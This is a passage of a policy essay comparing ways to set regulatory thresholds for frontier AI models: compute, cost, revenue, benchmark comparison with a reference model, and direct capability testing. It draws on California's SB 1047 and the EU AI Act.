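The early bill also had a way out for developers like the wasteful laboratory. A developer could declare before training that its model would have no hazardous capability, which the February text called a "positive safety determination". One way to do this was to compare the model with another. The planned model had to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks than one of two kinds of model:

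- a model outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- a model that had already qualified for the exemption.

The April text renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and added that the new model must not have greater general capability than the one it was compared with. The test resembled the comparison in Appendix 2 of the EU's Code of Practice but was stricter, because it required lower scores and the Code also accepts equal ones. Since each new model had to be weaker than an exempt one, a series of comparisons could not gradually raise the permitted level.

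The industry coalition called the exemption a catch-22, because developers had to judge a model's safety before they had a model to test. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could make the declaration. Those who couldn't could still train the model with safeguards in place, and the committee expected most developers to be in this group.

The comparison with a known model made an early declaration more realistic, but the requirement to do worse on every benchmark was demanding. A model that is 2 points weaker than its comparator on each of ten 500-question tests has only about an 8% chance of scoring lower on all ten, if the results are independent. Under the bill, a developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met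 the other requirements.

### From similar performance to cost

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). In June, amendments replaced the similar-performance clause with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the senator said he was "not looking to cover startups". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi regarded this replacement as the change that severely weakened the bill.

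The old definition covered a model that met either of two conditions, but the new one covered only a model that met both. The laboratory with the secret method would therefore have been exempt, however capable its model was.

The amendment also changed the direction the threshold would move. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, noted in July that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so at first the compute and cost tests had much the same effect. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, after four years $100 million buys about 3.7 × 10^26 operations, and only models above that figure are covered. If training had become three times as efficient each year, the similar-performance clause would have lowered the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^24 over the same period, roughly 300 times lower than the threshold set by cost.

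The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the limited duty exemption, which had relied on the same benchmarks as the deleted clause. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains that a state agency would update the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. The agency would therefore have had little power to respond to more efficient training. If it had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, models trained with that much compute would still have been exempt because they cost far less than $100 million.

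Later amendments relied on cost too. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes a permanent $10 million threshold for anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the final bill kept the compute and cost tests for new models. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

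The legislature had abandoned the similar-performance clause nearly four months before the veto, so the veto was not a judgement on it. Critics of the clause attacked its undefined benchmarks more effectively than the idea of covering equally capable models. A named reference model, a published test and a margin would have answered much of that criticism, but would not have satisfied those who wanted to exempt start-ups.

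### Capability and compute in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes capability the legal criterion and treats compute as evidence of it. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model can also qualify if the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and Article 52 lets the developer argue for an exception.

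This lets the Commission correct both mistakes. The wasteful laboratory has to notify the Commission, but it can present weak test results and ask to be released from the other duties. Heim and Koessler think this exception makes particular sense for models that are covered only because of their compute. The model made with the secret method falls below the compute threshold for the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to use this power for ESM3.

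Both corrections need an agreed way to compare models. The wasteful laboratory can't know how weak its results have to be, since the Act sets no margin. Heim and Koessler also find the meaning of "equivalent" capabilities or impact unclear. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, and how many businesses and individuals use the model. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that compute was the most concrete route into the rules, so it was likely to matter most in the near term. A test like Hobbhahn and colleagues' would make the capability criterion easier to apply directly.

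Some critics think capability is the wrong criterion. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output can come from many models, not just the most advanced. A small model built into important infrastructure could do more damage than a large one that few people use. They think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

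If they are right, the objection's first premise is wrong and better testing can't fix it, because two models that match on every test can pose very different risks. This is a good reason to have separate rules based on how widely people use a model. The reason is weaker for risks such as help with weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

### The advice against effective compute

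Heim and Koessler's reasons for advising regulators against effective compute mostly concern measurement:

- Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure performance, including which prompting methods to allow.
- Because effective compute combines compute with capability, it can look like a comprehensive measure of risk. Companies might then take risk assessment less seriously.
- Nobody can measure it before training.
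- If the measure is a benchmark, developers can manipulate it.
- Outsiders need confidential information to check it. A company that published its effective compute next to its actual compute would also reveal how efficient its methods are, which could intensify competition.

They don't reject the idea permanently. If researchers agreed on a standard basket of benchmarks, effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Since 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the proposal for the Joint Research Centre have provided candidates for the basket, but neither has become an agreed standard.

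A threshold tied to R uses the same conversion between performance and compute, so it has some of the same problems. How many depends on how the regulator uses the match test:

| Problem | Classification use | Calibration use |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure | Remains | Remains |
| Result unknown before training | Remains for every developer | Removed for developers, who only need the published number |
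| Manipulated tests | Each developer may escape with a low score | A low score matters only if the model would have lowered the threshold |
| Confidential information | Needed for every model tested | Needed for R and a few others |

Calibration therefore answers the practical objections much better than the objection about measurement. If two reasonable baskets give thresholds that differ by a factor of six, publishing one of them makes the law predictable but leaves the choice of basket just as arbitrary.

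Heim and Koessler prefer ordinary training compute as a first filter because of a trade-off between how easy a measure is to apply and how closely it tracks risk. An easy but crude measure should lead only to cheap duties that can be lifted later, such as notification and testing. A more accurate measure can justify expensive duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

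This advice suits a calibrated threshold well. A filter should let few dangerous models through, even if it stops many harmless ones, and a threshold set at the least compute needed to match R does roughly that. There then needs to be an easy way to exempt the harmless models, which means testing them individually. Classification use therefore returns for models above the threshold, but most developers still avoid the test because their models fall below it.

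### Regulating by capability directly

Capability tests are more closely related to risk than compute is. Heim and Koessler accept this, though they prefer compute as the first filter. The advantage of capability tests will grow if developers keep finding ways to improve models without more training compute.

Direct testing also avoids the design's hardest measurement, because the regulator doesn't have to know how much compute any model took, convert scores into FLOP or estimate the least compute needed to match R. Its mistakes also affect fewer companies. If the regulator tests 100 models that fall just short of R, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, classifying them by their results wrongly covers about five. If the regulator instead uses the results to calibrate a compute threshold, one lucky pass by a low-compute model could lower the threshold for everyone, unless a second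 test exposes the mistake.

The main difficulties are timing and enforcement. A law could require every developer to run a match test before releasing a model, but that would do nothing about theft during training or about models a company uses only internally. The regulator would also have to trust developers' own results or check a very large number of models.

Regulators have little experience to draw on outside the EU, the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU but not the United States or China. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the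 results. Most of the jurisdictions would have to build the necessary institutions before adopting capability-based regulation, though these findings don't show that it would fail.

### Regulating developers instead of models

The law could instead apply to companies that meet a size test, such as annual revenue or spending on AI research, and require them to manage the risks of all their models. Under a revenue test, a company could tell from last year's revenue whether the law covers it before it trains a model. Many safety duties also suit a whole company, because the same security team, reporting system and management usually deal with several models. And a company couldn't escape the law by splitting its compute among models or making one of them look weak.

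SB 1047's cost test was a step in this direction, although it still applied to individual models. In MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener describes the bill's targets as "well-resourced developers". For a later AI bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the compute threshold and added annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a "large developer", to spare small start-ups. It also required developers to state capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded them. The law would therefore select companies by revenue and compute, and use capability to determine what they had to report.

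A revenue test would exempt the laboratory with the secret method if it were a start-up, even though its model is the most worrying in the example. The test would also cover the wasteful laboratory if it belonged to a large company, whatever its model could do. A supermarket chain may earn far more than a leading AI laboratory, so the law would need some other test to identify AI developers. Spending on AI research would work better, but it would still miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

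A reference model could fill that gap. The law could cover a company as soon as any of its models matched R, and keep covering it for as long as it developed models of that kind. The regulator would then have to confirm only one match per company instead of testing every model, and the company would know its status before its next training run. The law would cover the laboratory with the secret method after its first match, without changing the threshold for everyone else. The laboratory's first matching model would still be trained without oversight, and the regulator would still have to find that model.
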